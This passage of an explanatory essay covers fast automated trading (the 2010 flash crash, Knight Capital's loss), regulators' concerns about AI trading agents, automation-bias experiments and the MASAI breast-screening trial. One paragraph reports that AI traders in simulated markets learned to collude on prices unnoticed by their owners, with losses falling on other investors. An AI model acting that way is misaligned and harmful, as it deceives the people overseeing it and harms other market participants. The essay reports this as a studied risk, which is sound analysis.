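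The count of races is reliable because the failed messages are direct evidence of them. The worldwide figure is much less certain, since it is extrapolated from nine weeks of data on one exchange. The 17% saving holds only if firms like A would pass on all the money they stopped losing. Budish had also already proposed a solution to the problem he is evaluating.

Defenders of fast trading dispute that the problem is large. The head of an industry lobby group, quoted by Aquilina and colleagues, called widespread racing of this kind "a myth", which is hard to maintain when races make up a fifth of trading. A better defence is that computers have made trading much cheaper, mainly by narrowing spreads. Aquilina and colleagues accept this, but note that most of the fall in costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over microseconds. In races, the six most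 active firms also used up more quotes than they supplied. They took about 80% of the shares traded and supplied about 42%.

Defenders also argue that fast traders improve prices for everyone by making them reflect news sooner. That is a good reason for some firms to watch the news closely, but a weak reason for them to compete over the last few microseconds, because once several firms have seen the same news, the price will adjust almost immediately whichever of them trades first.

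Batch auctions also face a more practical objection. An exchange that adopted them alone could lose business to exchanges that still execute trades immediately, and a trader who needs to buy in one market and sell in another might complete only one of the two trades. A regulator may therefore have to change the rules for many exchanges together, with little experience of how batch auctions work in a crisis.

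### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The race costs investors a little every day. Fast automated trading can also turn an ordinary sale into a crisis within minutes, as it did in the United States on 6 May 2010. The US regulators of securities and futures markets, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed what happened in a joint report.

Markets were already nervous about European government debt. At 2:32 in the afternoon, a large investor began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a future, a contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The crisis then built up in four steps:

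1. The investor's program aimed to make up 9% of the trading volume of the previous minute, with no limit on price or time.
2. Fast trading firms bought many of the contracts. These firms avoid holding much for long, so they soon began selling too.
3. With few other buyers around, they sold largely to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before.
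4. All this trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

The program treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. That assumption is reasonable on a normal day, but this volume came from firms passing the same contracts around. The sale took about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size by the same investor, which used some manual trading and programs that took account of price, had taken more than five hours. The sale was fast because the investor had chosen the 9% target, not because a rival had forced it to sell quickly.

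CME Group, which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, reports that the price finally dropped 12.75 points in about half a second. The drop triggered an automatic five-second pause in trading. When it resumed, the price stopped falling and then rose by more than 40 points, even though the investor's program kept selling for several more minutes. This suggests the market had been short of willing buyers, and that a few seconds were enough for some to return.

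The pause did not cover individual shares, where a second crisis was developing. Many firms had set their systems to stop after a sharp price move so that people could decide whether to continue, and many decided to withdraw. That was prudent for each firm, but it left hardly anyone to buy. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly wiping out $1 trillion, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). More than 20,000 trades went through at prices over 60% away from those of moments before, some at a penny and others at $100,000. The main indexes closed down only about 3%.

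Not everyone accepts that one sale set this off. CNNMoney notes that press reports identified the seller as the asset manager Waddell & Reed, which replied that it was one of possibly 250 investors trading at the time. CME Group attributes the fall in the last half-second to sales by several participants. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that some market participants doubted the regulators' explanation. US prosecutors later blamed part of the fall on Navinder Sarao, a trader in London who had placed large orders he meant to cancel, a practice known as spoofing. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016, but how much his orders contributed remains disputed.

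*The Flash Crash*, a study of trading records from that week, concludes that fast trading firms did not cause the crash, because they traded on 6 May just as they had on the three days before. Their unchanged behavior also points to a weakness of relying on their software. The software had a good record in ordinary conditions, but its strategy of buying and quickly reselling, which does little harm while other buyers are plentiful, can speed up a fall when they are not.

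### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost control of its software for 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, describes the causes.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A few days earlier, a technician updating the router had missed one of its eight servers, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the switch that had once turned on this function, so customers' orders activated it on that server. The function was designed to keep sending small orders until the customer's order was complete. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed shares and had not retested the function,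 so it did not stop when the customer's order was complete.

The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight eventually lost over $460 million on the shares it had bought and sold by mistake, about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

Nobody could have approved 1,500 trades a second, but people had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails with an error message naming the old function. These emails were defeaters, but Knight had not set them up as alerts and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw huge holdings building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit did not stop any orders, and the monitoring screen neither displayed it nor raised an alarm. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system.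 Its technicians tried to repair the router while it was trading, and they activated the old function on seven more servers by removing the new software, which had been working there.

Competition explains why Knight let the router send orders without approval, but not these failures. A second technician could have checked the update in minutes, days before any trading depended on it. A program could have compared the shares going out with the shares customers had ordered, and stopped the router when they no longer matched. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market. The SEC found that Knight guarded against that particular error but did not ask what else its systems might do.

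### Pauses and speed bumps

Knight needed a way to stop its own software, whereas a *circuit breaker* halts trading across a market when prices move too far. In the United States, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close halts all share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. There were four such halts in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, according to Mondaq's *Market disruption and US exchange developments*. Fifteen minutes is a real decision window, long enough for people to find out why prices are falling and whether their own software is part of the reason.

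Markets Media's *Circuit breakers effective for managing volatility* reports that the exchanges' international association studied the 2020 halts and concluded that they had relieved pressure on the market. The association has an interest in finding that halts work, and nobody can observe how the same days would have gone without them. Evidence on pauses in single shares is mixed. In Tokyo, they have helped most with rarely traded shares and less with volatile shares that were already falling, especially when the whole market was down. In London, they may not have improved later trading in the paused share, but they helped keep trouble from spreading to other shares in falling markets.

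Halts can also do harm. *Market-wide circuit breakers*, by the trading firm Optiver, describes periods outside normal hours when a price limit stopped the E-mini from falling further while a fund that tracks the same index kept trading. The prices diverged, and once the limit ended, the E-mini moved to the fund's price every time, so the limit had only delayed the fall. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within days, after it had twice closed the market early. Chinese regulators thought that investors had rushed to sell before a halt could stop them.

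These results are consistent if a halt helps when prices fall for lack of buyers, as in the flash crash, but does little when they fall because of bad news. However, an exchange has to set the trigger before it knows which kind of fall it will face.

A *speed bump* is a much shorter delay that an exchange adds to incoming orders, such as the 350 microseconds used by the US exchange IEX. Delaying every message equally would not help firm A in the example above, because its cancellation would be delayed as long as B's order and B would keep any lead. Some exchanges have proposed delaying only the orders that would trade against an existing quote. A could then cancel in time, but it could also withdraw its quote when an ordinary investor was about to accept it, which would make its quotes less dependable. Aquilina and colleagues found no broad consensus among regulators about such measures.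 Even a successful speed bump would only change which computer wins, because 350 microseconds is too short for a person to reconsider a trade.

### What regulators fear from AI traders

The programs in the flash crash and at Knight followed fixed instructions. Central banks now worry about AI agents, which can devise trading strategies and carry them out with little human direction. Few firms have given AI this much control. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* reports a 2026 survey in which 5% of asset managers had given AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades.

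The main fear is herding. In *Agents of change* (2026), Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that agents could worsen a crisis if they all responded to the same events in the same way. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined the same danger in November 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

Testing each firm's system separately would not reveal this risk. Suppose ten firms each have a system that wrongly sells everything on one day in a hundred. If the errors are independent, at least one firm sells by mistake on about one day in ten, which the market can probably absorb, and all ten almost never sell by mistake on the same day. If the firms use the same AI model and it makes the same error everywhere, all ten sell at once on one day in a hundred. Each firm's error rate is the same in both cases,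 so a firm could have good evidence for relying on its own system while the market was becoming fragile.

AI traders might also collude. In simulated markets, they have learned to keep prices favourable to themselves without communicating. According to American Banker's *Cook sees risk in gen AI manipulated financial trading*, Lisa Cook, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, has cited such findings but also noted research suggesting that collusion is unlikely. A firm whose software did collude would probably not notice anything wrong, because the software would be making money and the losses would fall on other investors.

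Fast automated decisions could also spread beyond trading firms. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that another Federal Reserve governor, Michael Barr, has warned that agents acting for ordinary bank customers could accelerate a bank run. An agent that moves a customer's savings at the first rumour may serve that customer well, but a bank can fail if thousands of agents do the same within minutes.

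Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* quotes Breeden's view that relying on a person to oversee every action an agent takes "is unlikely to be realistic". The Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, using simulations to study which features of agents lead to herding. It is also considering whether markets need circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

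A switch designed for faulty models would need some way to detect them. In the first few minutes, agents selling because of a shared error may look just like agents selling because of real bad news. A circuit breaker that responds only to prices doesn't have to tell them apart, but it will sometimes halt a market that is working properly.

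## What time pressure and response speed do to human judgment

Nobody can review a trade that takes microseconds, but many automated outputs reach a person who has a few seconds to accept or reject them. For example, a pathologist sees an AI system's estimate beside a slide, or an airport screener sees a warning beside an X-ray image. Whether that person improves the outcome depends on how often they catch the machine's errors and how often they override it when it is right, and haste could worsen either. In experiments, time pressure usually makes people worse at the task, but its effect on how much they rely on the machine is much less consistent. The speed of an answer also affects how good people think it is, even when speed has nothing to do with quality.

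### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Before some genetic tests on a tumour sample, a pathologist estimates what percentage of its cells are cancerous, because a sample with too few can give a false negative result. Counting the cells would be more accurate but takes too long for routine work. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 people who do such work, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage in 20 images. Two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images.

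The researchers used answers from a working AI system, not invented ones. It was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Even so, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

The researchers then looked for cases in which the advice did harm. One kind of DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so they counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the expert had moved across the threshold to agree with the AI. The change corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and made a correct answer wrong in 38.

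The AI could reduce the average error and still spoil more answers than it corrected among these 67, because an estimate can move closer to the true figure and still lead to the wrong decision. Suppose the true figure is 20%, the expert first says 12% and the AI says 42%. If the expert settles on 27%, halfway between them, the error shrinks from 8 points to 7, but the sample now seems suitable for a test that may miss a mutation.

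Of the 38 spoiled answers, 19 came with the countdown and 19 without it, but the average error was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent.

The evidence for both halves of that conclusion is thin. With only 19 cases in each condition, the study could easily have missed a one-third increase in the frequency of errors. The difference in error size is 8.4 points, but the spread of the errors implies a standard error of about 6 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

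Rosbach and colleagues suggest that the errors grew because hurried experts relied more on the AI. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure. An earlier account of the experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), reports a rise from 0.58 to 0.65 for the 38 spoiled answers alone. If the expert and the AI are 40 points apart, moving 65% of the way instead of 58% adds less than 3 points of error. Extra reliance therefore probably explains only part of the 8.4 points.

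The figure of 38 may also include cases where experts crossed the line only because their estimates vary from day to day, since nobody repeated the task without the AI. And 38 out of 560, or about 7%, understates how often experts gave in to bad advice, because the 560 include images on which the AI was right.

### Not looking, or looking and following anyway

The radiologist who thought a lung nodule was suspicious but followed the system anyway showed what Jovchevski and colleagues call *strong automation bias*. They also describe *weak automation bias*, in which the person never consults accessible evidence against the output, and they regard this as negligence.

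In a study by Lyell and colleagues (2017), 120 final-year medical students used simulated prescribing software. In simple cases, incorrect advice led to 65.8% more wrong actions than no advice, partly because the students looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake. A clearer display might help people who don't check this information, but those who check it and still follow the system need to know more about when it fails.

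The pathology experiment may not show the strong form of automation bias, though Jovchevski and colleagues cite it as an example because the experts had already reached the right answer on their own. The experts had done so two weeks earlier, and in the second round the AI's estimate was on the screen from the start. Any who had forgotten their first estimate had no contrary judgment to set aside. They may have examined the image less carefully, which would be weak automation bias, or started from the AI's number and adjusted it too little, which psychologists call *anchoring*.

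To separate these explanations, researchers need a record of what people looked at. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey had participants uncover each image with a mouse, so the researchers knew how much of it each participant had seen before deciding.

An experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), which Jovchevski and colleagues also cite, is a better example of strong automation bias. Participants used another player's record to judge whether that player would cooperate with them, and some then received advice. Among participants who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6% chose to cooperate without advice, compared with 44% after an "AI" advised them to. Advice from a human expert had no significant effect. Those who cooperated after the AI's advice were acting against a judgment they had just formed. They also had little reason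 to do so, since the label "AI" didn't indicate how often the advice was right.

### When an unsure expert defers

One objection to claims of strong automation bias is that the people they describe may be acting rationally. A pathologist who is unsure of an estimate and has seen the AI do well before may have good reason to trust the AI more. If so, the pathologist isn't biased, even when the AI turns out to be wrong.

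Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. A person's self-confidence may affect how much they trust a system, but not whether that trust is warranted. In their example, a loan officer is considering a small business with irregular but legitimate income. The officer thinks the applicant is probably creditworthy, but isn't confident, and an AI system rates the applicant as high risk. The officer knows that the system's training data contained too few people with this kind of income, but defers because the system has usually been right. Jovchevski and colleagues say that if the decision proves incorrect, it was biased, however unsure the officer felt.

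The example works because the officer knows that the applicant is outside the domain for which the system was validated. That is a reason to distrust the system here, even if the officer is unsure of their own judgment. But the example does not show that the pathologists were biased, since they may have had no comparable reason to distrust the AI on a particular image.

In the pathology data, the experts' reliance on the AI seems fairly sensible. Excluding ties, the AI's estimate was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate in 297 cases and further away in 234. Someone who could not tell which estimate was closer would do reasonably well by weighting the two about equally. The experts came close to that, with an average weight of 0.55 on their own estimate and 0.44 on the AI's.

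The experts also seem to have had some ability to tell good advice from bad. They gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was better than their own and 0.30 when it was worse. Part of that difference may not reflect that ability, because an expert whose first estimate was poor would tend to do better on a second look, and so move towards a more accurate AI estimate even while ignoring it.

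The 2026 paper by Rosbach and colleagues analyses confidence, which the earlier account did not. Each extra point of confidence in the first estimate, on a five-point scale, went with 0.03 less reliance on the AI. Unsure experts deferred more, as the objection predicts, but the least and most confident differed in reliance by only about 0.12. These averages don't show whether the 38 spoiled answers came mainly from unsure experts.

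The objection therefore seems right about many of the pathologists, though not about the loan officer. Giving the AI substantial weight lowered the average error, though it also spoiled some answers. Calling those answers biased would require showing that the experts could have recognised the AI's mistakes at the time. The screen marked the cells the AI had detected, so a careful expert with no countdown might have spotted some of the mistakes. That would have been much harder in ten seconds, and Jovchevski and colleagues themselves exclude evidence that is technically available but out of practical reach.

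### Screening luggage in 4.5 seconds

Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-ray images of luggage. Some participants worked alone, while others had advice from a highly reliable or a less reliable system. In one experiment, these participants received the advice before inspecting the image. In another, they inspected the image first, then saw the advice and made a final decision.

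In the experiment where the advice came first, the shorter time limit reduced performance both for people who had a system to help them and for people working alone. In the experiment where the advice came second, it reduced performance only for people working alone. This suggests that a reviewer should look at the case before seeing the machine's answer, at least when there is time for both. However, other differences between the two experiments may have contributed.

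In both experiments, people using an automated system mostly did worse than the system would have done alone. An earlier study by Rice and Keller (2009) had suggested that time pressure could help with this problem. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* reports that people in that study who had enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable system and did worse than the system did. Under time pressure, they tended to comply, and then equalled or beat the system.

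Rieger and Manzey found no such improvement. Even if haste does make people comply, it is a poor way to benefit from a reliable system, because hurried people may also comply when the system is wrong. An organisation with good evidence that the system does better alone should let it decide and save the cost of the reviewer.

### Cognitive surrender

People also consult chatbots on problems they could work out themselves. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call it *cognitive surrender* when people adopt an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. They distinguish this from using a tool for one step, such as a calculator for a sum, while still thinking about the problem.

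Their three experiments, with 1,372 participants in total, used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. The first experiment had 359 participants:

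| Condition | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Average confidence was 77% among people with the chatbot and 65% among those without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

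These participants gained from having the chatbot, although "surrender" suggests a failure. With a chatbot that was right half the time, they solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for people without one. If people treated the chatbot the same way whatever its accuracy, it would raise their scores as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice. But it is worrying that people rejected only one in five of the wrong answers, even though checking could be quick. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, for example, a 10-cent ball would mean a $1.10 bat and a total of $1.20 instead of $1.10.

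In the second experiment, 228 of the 485 participants had 30 seconds for each puzzle and the rest had no limit. On puzzles without the chatbot, accuracy was 33% with the time limit and 47% with no limit. But hurried participants did not consult the chatbot more often (50% of puzzles, compared with 54%), and they followed its wrong answers about as often (72%, compared with 75%). They followed its right answers less often (67%, compared with 80%), though some may have run out of time. Shaw and Nave found no reliable change in people's ability to tell right advice from wrong.

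Time pressure can still strengthen the case for using a mediocre system, because it makes unaided judgment worse. Among people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, accuracy without a time limit was 80% when the chatbot was right and 20% when it was wrong. With the limit, the figures were 71% and 12%. For these people to match the unaided scores, the chatbot would have to be right about 44% of the time without a limit, but only about 35% with one. This comparison is rough, since people who chose to use the chatbot may differ from those who did not.

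Researchers often assume that time pressure increases reliance. *Offloading Score* (2026), for instance, tests a new measure of reliance by checking whether programmers score higher with one hour for a task than with four. The pathology experiment fits that assumption, but Shaw and Nave's does not. This may be because the pathologists saw the AI's estimate without asking for it, whereas consulting a chatbot takes up some of the 30 seconds.

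In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback reduced surrender somewhat, but wrong advice still lowered accuracy. AI advice can also discourage people from admitting ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice was wrong and participants had an incentive to be accurate. The AI was almost always wrong in that study, so it is unknown whether the effect is as strong when advice is usually right. The effect matters wherever suspending judgment is useful. For example, a bank's option to hold a doubtful payment helps only if its staff notice their doubt.

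### How speed changes the way people judge an answer

People also judge an answer's quality partly by how long it takes to arrive. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, ran seven studies with 1,928 participants. In one, people imagined that they were university admissions officers receiving predictions about students' success, some "immediately" and others "after a long pause". They rated an algorithm's slow predictions as less accurate than its fast ones, but a human colleague's slow predictions as more accurate. They never saw the predictions themselves, so they could judge only by source and speed.

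The differences were small, but they appeared with several kinds of prediction. In a study of sports predictions with an incentive for accuracy, people were also more willing to rely on an algorithm's quick predictions. Efendić and colleagues attribute the contrast to how difficult people think the task is. Slow people and slow algorithms both seem to be making an effort, but people see that effort as a good sign only in humans, because they think prediction is hard for humans and easy for algorithms.

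Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, found that a delay could improve people's ratings of a chatbot's answers. They had 240 people use a chatbot for writing or advice and made them wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first word of each answer. On a seven-point scale, people rated the answers 5.8 for thoughtfulness after 2 seconds and 6.1 after either 9 or 20. They also rated the answers as slightly more useful after 9 seconds than after 2. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 (31%) took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, and about 14% suspected a technical problem.

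The delay did not measurably affect how much people trusted the information, how many requests they made or how often they copied the text. Tan and colleagues tested seven ratings, so the result for usefulness could easily be due to chance, though the one for thoughtfulness is stronger.

*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied a French government website where visitors ask two anonymous chatbots a question and vote for the better answer. From March 2026, the site saved money by sometimes reusing an answer the same chatbot had already given to the same question. Visitors saw, at random, either a new answer, which appeared gradually as the chatbot wrote it, or a stored one, which typically filled the screen in 0.3 seconds.

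The researchers had decisive (non-tied) votes on both forms of delivery for 265 texts. The same texts won 57% of these votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once. Voters were also more likely to call them superficial or incorrect when they appeared at once. The draw did not assign these 265 texts evenly, but among answers to the same question, where delivery was effectively random, appearing at once lowered the chance of winning by about 26 percentage points.

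People may have thought more effort went into the gradual answer, or found it easier to follow as it appeared. Chen and colleagues cannot tell which. Seeing a complete stored answer beside one that was still growing also contributed. When both answers were stored, they still received fewer approving clicks, but the drop was smaller. Many of the questions were short and common, such as the capital of France, so the effect may differ for a professional reading a long report.

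Among answers that appeared gradually, slower ones had no detectable advantage in winning. In data from about 324,000 conversations, doubling the wait could have raised an answer's chance of winning by at most about 1.4 percentage points. It did reduce the chance that the visitor asked a second question by about 1.3 points, from 23%. Visitors can test an answer by asking a follow-up question, so they may check a slow system's answers less.

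These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers varied different things. Efendić and colleagues described a pause before a prediction, a task people expect to be easy for an algorithm. Tan and colleagues added a pause before help with writing or advice, where people may expect an AI to need time to think. Chen and colleagues compared showing text gradually with showing it all at once, which may not have the same effect as a wait before the text begins. The studies also measured different outcomes, and Tan and colleagues found that people can consider an answer more thoughtful without trusting it more. Six years of using chatbots may also have changed what people think a pause means, although none of these studies tested this.

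### Why response time is poor evidence of quality

In each of these experiments, people's judgments changed with the delivery even though the delivery did not indicate quality. A user can learn something about an answer from a pause only if good and bad answers tend to take different amounts of time, and often they don't. An answer may be slow because it is long or because many people are using the service, and fast because the provider had already stored it.

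Users can misread a delay even when the system is using the time to do more work. Suppose a system spends 2 seconds on easy questions and gets 98% right, and spends 20 seconds on hard questions and gets 80% right. With only 2 seconds, it would have got 60% of the hard questions right. Its slow answers are wrong ten times as often as its fast ones, so a user who trusts slow answers more is trusting the less accurate ones. But a user who concludes that the system should always answer quickly would make it less accurate on hard questions.

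Companies can also change the delay without changing the answer. Tan and colleagues describe response time as something designers can tune, and the French website's programmers had tried to make stored answers appear gradually, like new ones. A company could use the same technique to make a careless answer look considered. If a system offers a fast mode and a slow one, users can choose between them by comparing their measured accuracy on the relevant kind of question. Users who have that evidence learn little more from the response time.

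## Breast-cancer screening: saving labour with evidence from a trial

A radiologist reads about 50 screening mammograms an hour, or one every 72 seconds, according to the estimate used by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. A woman can usually wait a few days for her result, but many countries are short of breast radiologists, so the time pressure comes from staffing rather than the disease. A Swedish screening programme has used AI to cut this reading by almost half. Saving work was a large part of the appeal, but the programme tested the change in a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women.

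### One reader or two

European guidelines recommend *double reading*, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram. Lång and colleagues cite an analysis of earlier studies in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. The second readings for 1,000 women take about 20 hours, nearly all of it spent on healthy women, which works out to roughly 45 hours for each extra cancer found.

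The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could pick out the mammograms that need a second reader. For women in the AI group, it worked like this:

1. **Score.** A program called Transpara gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. **Allocation.** One radiologist reads examinations that score 1 to 9, and two read those that score 10.
3. **Reading.** The radiologist sees the score from the start, examines the images, and only then turns on marks that highlight suspicious spots. The marks are available for scores of 8 and above.
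4. **Decision.** The radiologist decides whether to recall the woman for more tests, and can take a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists.

Radiologists therefore deferred to the software about whether a second opinion was needed, but not about the diagnosis. They were told to recall women with scores in the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, yet they recalled only 39% of those women.

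In the pathology experiment, experts saw the AI's estimate before judging the image afresh. In MASAI, radiologists saw the AI's risk score straight away but its marks only later. Lång and colleagues wanted the score to make radiologists more watchful with high-risk images and less ready to recall women with low-risk ones. The danger is that a cancer with a low score gets only one reader, who has just learned that cancer is unlikely.

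### What the trial found

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women from four screening sites to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. Sixteen radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's images to read. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the *interval cancers*, those diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years.

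| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

In the MASAI trial, the AI group needed 44% less reading than the control group, saving about 970 hours, and screening found 29% more cancers with almost the same number of false positives. The control group received the slower, more careful alternative, which is the right comparison when the time limit is a choice. The evidence can therefore justify a hospital in adopting this system purely to save hours, as long as the hospital's conditions resemble the trial's.

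But MASAI both removed most second readings and gave the remaining readers AI scores and marks. The marks may have raised detection while the loss of second readers lowered it. To separate these effects, the trial would have needed a third group, with AI and two readers for everyone. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier Swedish study that tested nearly that arrangement and found that two radiologists plus AI did better than two radiologists alone. So MASAI shows that this system is a good replacement for ordinary double reading, but not that a second reader adds nothing once AI is available.

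### Why finding more cancers is not enough

A screening programme can find more cancers without helping anyone, because some cancers would never have caused harm. Finding and treating these is called *overdiagnosis*. Lång and colleagues note that with an older generation of detection software, detection of in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, rose by 34%, but detection of invasive cancers did not rise. The software also produced more false positives, and the results did not justify its use in screening.

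Counting interval cancers is a better test than counting detected cancers because interval cancers include those that screening missed. They also generally have a worse prognosis. Some grow too fast for any reader to have seen them, but when researchers look back at the earlier mammograms, they find highly suspicious signs in 20% to 30% of interval cancers.

The rates in the table correspond to 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all the extra cancers had been about to cause symptoms, the drop in interval cancers should have been much larger. The gap must come from some mixture of cancers that the next screening would have found, cancers that would never have caused harm, and chance.

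The types of tumour help somewhat to decide between these possibilities. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and the number of low-grade in situ cancers was the same in both groups, which suggests that overdiagnosis was limited. However, the largest increase among invasive cancers was in grade I, the least aggressive (100 compared with 67). The next round of screening should provide more evidence, since the AI group should then have fewer cancers if the software only found them sooner. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that none of MASAI's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

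Gommers and colleagues also report that *sensitivity*, the share of all these cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Overdiagnosis would also raise sensitivity, so the difference is not independent confirmation. If screening had caught 76 harmless cancers in the control group in addition to the 262 it did catch, and the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would have been 78%.

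### What "non-inferior" means

Gommers and colleagues describe the interval cancer rate with AI as *non-inferior*. This means that the data rule out its being worse than the standard rate by more than a margin fixed in advance. MASAI's margin was 20%, and the calculation runs as follows:

1. The control group had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women. A rate 20% higher would be 2.11.
2. The AI group had 1.55, which is 0.88 times the control group's rate.
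3. Chance could have affected both figures. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher.
4. Since 1.18 is below 1.20, the AI system passes.

It passed narrowly, but the result does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes a ratio of 1. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) overstates the result by saying that AI "achieved" a 12% reduction. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* correctly calls the reduction nonsignificant.

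Non-inferiority is still a stronger finding than "no significant difference". If a trial a tenth of the size had found the same rates, with about 8 interval cancers in one group and 9 in the other, the confidence interval for their ratio would have run from roughly 0.34 to 2.25. That trial would also have found no significant difference, but it could not have ruled out a doubling of the interval-cancer rate.

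The choice of margin is a value judgment. Lång and colleagues say that they set it by considering workload and interval cancers together. If the AI system only just met the 20% margin, it would lead to 0.35 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women and save about 18 hours of reading, or one extra interval cancer for every 52 hours saved. A second reader normally spends 45 hours on each extra cancer found, so the margin is roughly consistent with the trade-off screening programmes already accept. The margin is also easier to defend if the saved hours are used to see patients with symptoms sooner than if they are used to cut the budget.

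The researchers also decided in advance that they could halt the trial after 80,000 women if detection in the AI group was as low as 3 per 1,000. This limit was lenient, since the programme normally found about 5 per 1,000, but merely convenient deference has no such limit.

### Other programmes, scanners and versions

MASAI tested one version of one program, on one manufacturer's scanners, with mostly experienced radiologists at a single reading centre. Those radiologists recalled about 2% of women, which is low by international standards. Results could differ if any of these conditions were different.

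Studies elsewhere have mostly found that AI raises detection. Hernström and colleagues describe a Spanish study of 11,998 women in which detection rose from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000, but the recall rate, already 6.2%, rose to 6.6%, and the system did not reduce the reading workload. *AI breast cancer screening detects 10% more cases whilst cutting radiologist workload* (Pickover, 2026) reports a British trial suggesting that AI could increase detection by 10.4%. The European position paper cites two non-randomised studies in which detection rose by 17% and 18%. None of these figures covers interval cancers, the measure that matters most, and the evidence on those still comes largely from one Swedish centre.

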